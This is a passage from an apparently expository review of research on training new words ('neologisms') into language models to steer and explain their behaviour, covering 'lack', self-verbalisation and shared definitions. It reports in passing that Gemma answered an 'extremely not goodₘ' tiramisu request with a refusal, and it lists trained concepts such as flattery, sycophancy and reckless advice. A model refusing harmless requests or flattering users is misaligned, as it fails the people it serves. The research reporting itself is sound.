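Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

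Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on Gemma with three new words. The first replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is at least 600 words". The model never met the length requirements on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but it met them much more often when the request used the new word.

The second word was for diversity. The researchers had another model write several different answers to each question, then trained the word so that Gemma would favour each new answer over the one before it. As a test, they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a given number within ten attempts 69 percent of the time, but Gemma picked 5 and 7 so often that it had only about a 20 percent chance of finding the number in 100 attempts. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

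These two words help a model follow instructions that people can already express, whereas the third was an attempt to learn something from the model. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word, "goodₘ", to make Gemma favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. They then asked for responses that were "extremely goodₘ" or "extremely not goodₘ". Gemma scored the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2.

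The difference is in the right direction, and Gemma had not seen the negated phrase in training. But the paper gives no scores for the ordinary word "good" in the same sentences, so it is unclear how much the new word added. People can also easily describe what they learned from the experiment in plain English. Gemma's "extremely goodₘ" recipe for tiramisu was effusive, and its "extremely not goodₘ" reply was a refusal, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals.

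### Can a model explain its new word?

In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training examples:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

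The average was 92 percent. The researchers then asked the model to explain what the words meant, which they call self-verbalisation. They had not trained it on any definitions, but it described "wrong" answers as lacking "complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared them to "a digital shrug".

A model can easily invent such an explanation, so the researchers tested it by replacing the word with the explanation and checking whether the model behaved the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Instructions that another model had compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions closed 83 percent of the gap on average. Among single-word synonyms, the first closed 25 percent and the best closed 39 percent.

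The check shows only that an explanation has a similar effect on the score, not that it is correct. The training examples for "wrong" were factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers. The compiled instruction told the model to reply with a random word, or even a random string of characters, and closed 127 percent of the gap. Gibberish could score very well because the score measured only how wrong the answers were. A person who relied on that instruction would have a poor idea of the word's training examples.

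Some of the synonyms may reflect the word each embedding started from in training. The embeddings for words about length started as copies of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for a word that makes the model overuse "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms seem to describe the starting word at least as much as the learned concept. Repeating the training from several unrelated words and keeping only the synonyms that recur would help separate the two.

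### "Lack" and other machine-only synonyms

The best-known result came from an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" among the synonyms. They assumed this was a mistake but still tested "lack" by adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and its recipe for tiramisu was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The median length for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had not been trained on the new word, fell from 37 sentences to 4.

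Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on a model. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, "lack" describes the trained word better than "single-sentence" does, because asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone.

It is less clear how unusual "lack" is. In the later, more systematic experiment, asking for a "text" answer reduced the average to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack" did, while asking for a "record" answer had no effect. Perhaps many nouns shorten Gemma's answers when used in that odd sentence. Testing many arbitrary nouns would show whether "lack" stands out. "Machine-only" may also be too strong, since an answer that lacks detail is short, and people can see the connection once someone points it out.

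According to the same blog post, nobody has yet established when self-verbalisation works. It may work less well for concepts that are not closely tied to particular words.

### Comparison with fine-tuning and plain instructions

Park and colleagues compared new words with fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training its parameters. They tested both methods on Mistral 7B with two concepts: answers of under 50 words and answers suitable for schoolchildren. Each new word required training 4,096 numbers, while their version of fine-tuning required training about 3.4 million. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed.

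| Method | Short answers | Answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in ordinary English | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | −16.5% (87% using the median) | 60.3% |
| Both new words in one prompt | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new words did better than fine-tuning, but Park and colleagues caution that they did not look for the best way to fine-tune. Their fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which explains the negative figure.

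The first row matters more for deciding whether coined words are necessary. The instruction in ordinary English worked as well as the new word for short answers and better for children's answers. This is not surprising, because the researchers had used the same instruction to generate the training examples. A fairer test would use a concept that is hard to describe in a prompt.

The follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues includes one such concept: responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. With five examples in the prompt, the model produced such a response 28 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent with a trained word. But this kind of success is limited, because a person who has read a one-sentence description of what the word was trained to do still could not pick out the more probable of two responses.

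In the same study, words trained on a single form of request closed only 75 percent of the gap on average when the researchers varied the wording, compared with 96 percent for words trained on several forms. New words can also combine with others, although not always well. Berthon and colleagues taught models words for operations on strings of digits, and the words also worked together with operations absent from their training. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) reports evidence that new words such as "[wug]" and "[wugs]" can take part in grammatical agreement even when a model learns them from pictures. In Park and colleagues' experiment, however, using both words in one prompt was less effective for each concept than using one.

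When asked to explain the word for children's answers, their model also occasionally coined terms of its own, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the trained word. There is no reason to treat "poornessily" as the name of a concept without evidence that the model uses it consistently.

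### Controlling a model is different from naming something

A new word that makes a model produce a behaviour might not help the model recognise that behaviour. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in a pilot study with two small Qwen models and three concepts. They tested whether a model could tell which passages showed the behaviour behind a new word, and consistently choose which of two passages showed more of it. Words trained only on requests of the form "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases. Words trained on questions, such as whether a passage contained the behaviour or which change would remove it, passed for every model and concept, though one of 18 repeated runs narrowly failed.

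The opposite can happen too. In larger models, Africa and Holmes trained words for reckless advice, mostly on such questions. Before any further training, an ordinary English label multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by at least 50. The new word multiplied them by two to five in one model and did not raise them in another. A model may therefore learn to use a word as a name without the word much affecting what it does.

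Neither kind of training says anything about a particular feature. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim introduce "sentimentₘ" as a name for something found inside a network, but their method trains words only on prompts and responses. Two words could both produce short answers by acting on different features. To connect a trained word to a latent, a researcher would have to show at least that:

- the latent becomes more active when the word is in the prompt,
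- removing the latent weakens the word's effect but not that of unrelated instructions, and
- the model applies the word to passages that activate the latent, even when nobody has asked for that behaviour.

The third test requires a model that can write the word or answer questions about it. In the follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues, the new words could appear only in prompts, but Africa and Holmes also trained the model to produce them.

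An informal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes closer to linking a word with a direction. The experimenter computed a steering vector for "evil", the difference between the model's average activations on evil and normal responses, then trained a new word on text the model wrote while steered with this vector. When asked about the word, the model described something more like existential dread than evil.

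The experimenter checked this by prompting the model to be "dreadful but not evil". The responses scored about 19 out of 100 for evil, compared with 93 for the steered responses, but their activations lay about as far along the "evil" vector. So the vector responds to dread even when the text contains little evil. It may respond to both, since a prompt for "evil but not dreadful" responses gave nearly as strong a result. The same method suggested "warmth" as a better description of a vector for sycophancy.

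This is one of the more convincing uses of a coined word. The experimenter could test the model's explanation against both the activations and the behaviour, and this raised doubt about an existing label. It did not lead to a permanent new term, because "dread" and "warmth" are ordinary words.

### What would make a coined word shared?

People can't read an embedding, so a word that exists only as one means nothing to them. A shared term needs at least a definition, some clear examples and some boundary cases, in a form that both people and models can use. Models don't always need training to use a new term. When Hewitt and colleagues defined words through ten examples in the prompt, Gemma closed 46 percent of the gap on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96 percent. A person can read the same examples and disagree with the model about what they have in common.

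A definition alone may not produce the same usage. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained a word for "hallucinations" (false answers that a model makes up) on 20 paragraphs of definitions. They told Llama 3.1 8B not to generate what the word stood for, then asked it 1,000 factual questions. The totals were almost the same when they gave the same instruction with all the definitions in the prompt.

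| | Correct | Made up | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained word | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| Definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |

However, the two methods often gave different results on the same question. Sastre and Rosá measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The score was 0.35, which implies that the outcomes matched on about 64 percent of questions, compared with 45 percent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the model's sensitivity to any change in its prompt. Even so, similar totals don't show that two users of a word mean the same thing by it.

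The same measure could test whether people use a coined term in the same way. Suppose two people learn the term from the same definition and examples, without talking to each other, and then go through the same 100 new passages. Each applies the term to 10 passages, but they have only 4 in common. They agree on 88 of the 100 passages, but they would agree on 82 by chance, so κ is only 0.33.

The readers' use of the word also has to match the model's. Two readers might both take "goodₘ" to mean "helpful" and apply it identically, while Gemma scores the passages by some other standard. Researchers should therefore compare the readers' choices with each other and with either the feature's activations or the model's use of the word. Boundary cases are especially useful here, for the same reason as near misses in a detection test.

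Such an entry for the trained word behind "lack" might define it as "an answer reduced to its essential words, with no introduction or explanation" and give the tiramisu recipe as a clear example. Boundary cases could include a polite answer in one complete sentence, a long list of fragments, and a bare "No". If the model and independent readers classified these cases the same way, the term would have a usable meaning. Writing the definition might also make the new word unnecessary, since "telegraphic" already describes this style.
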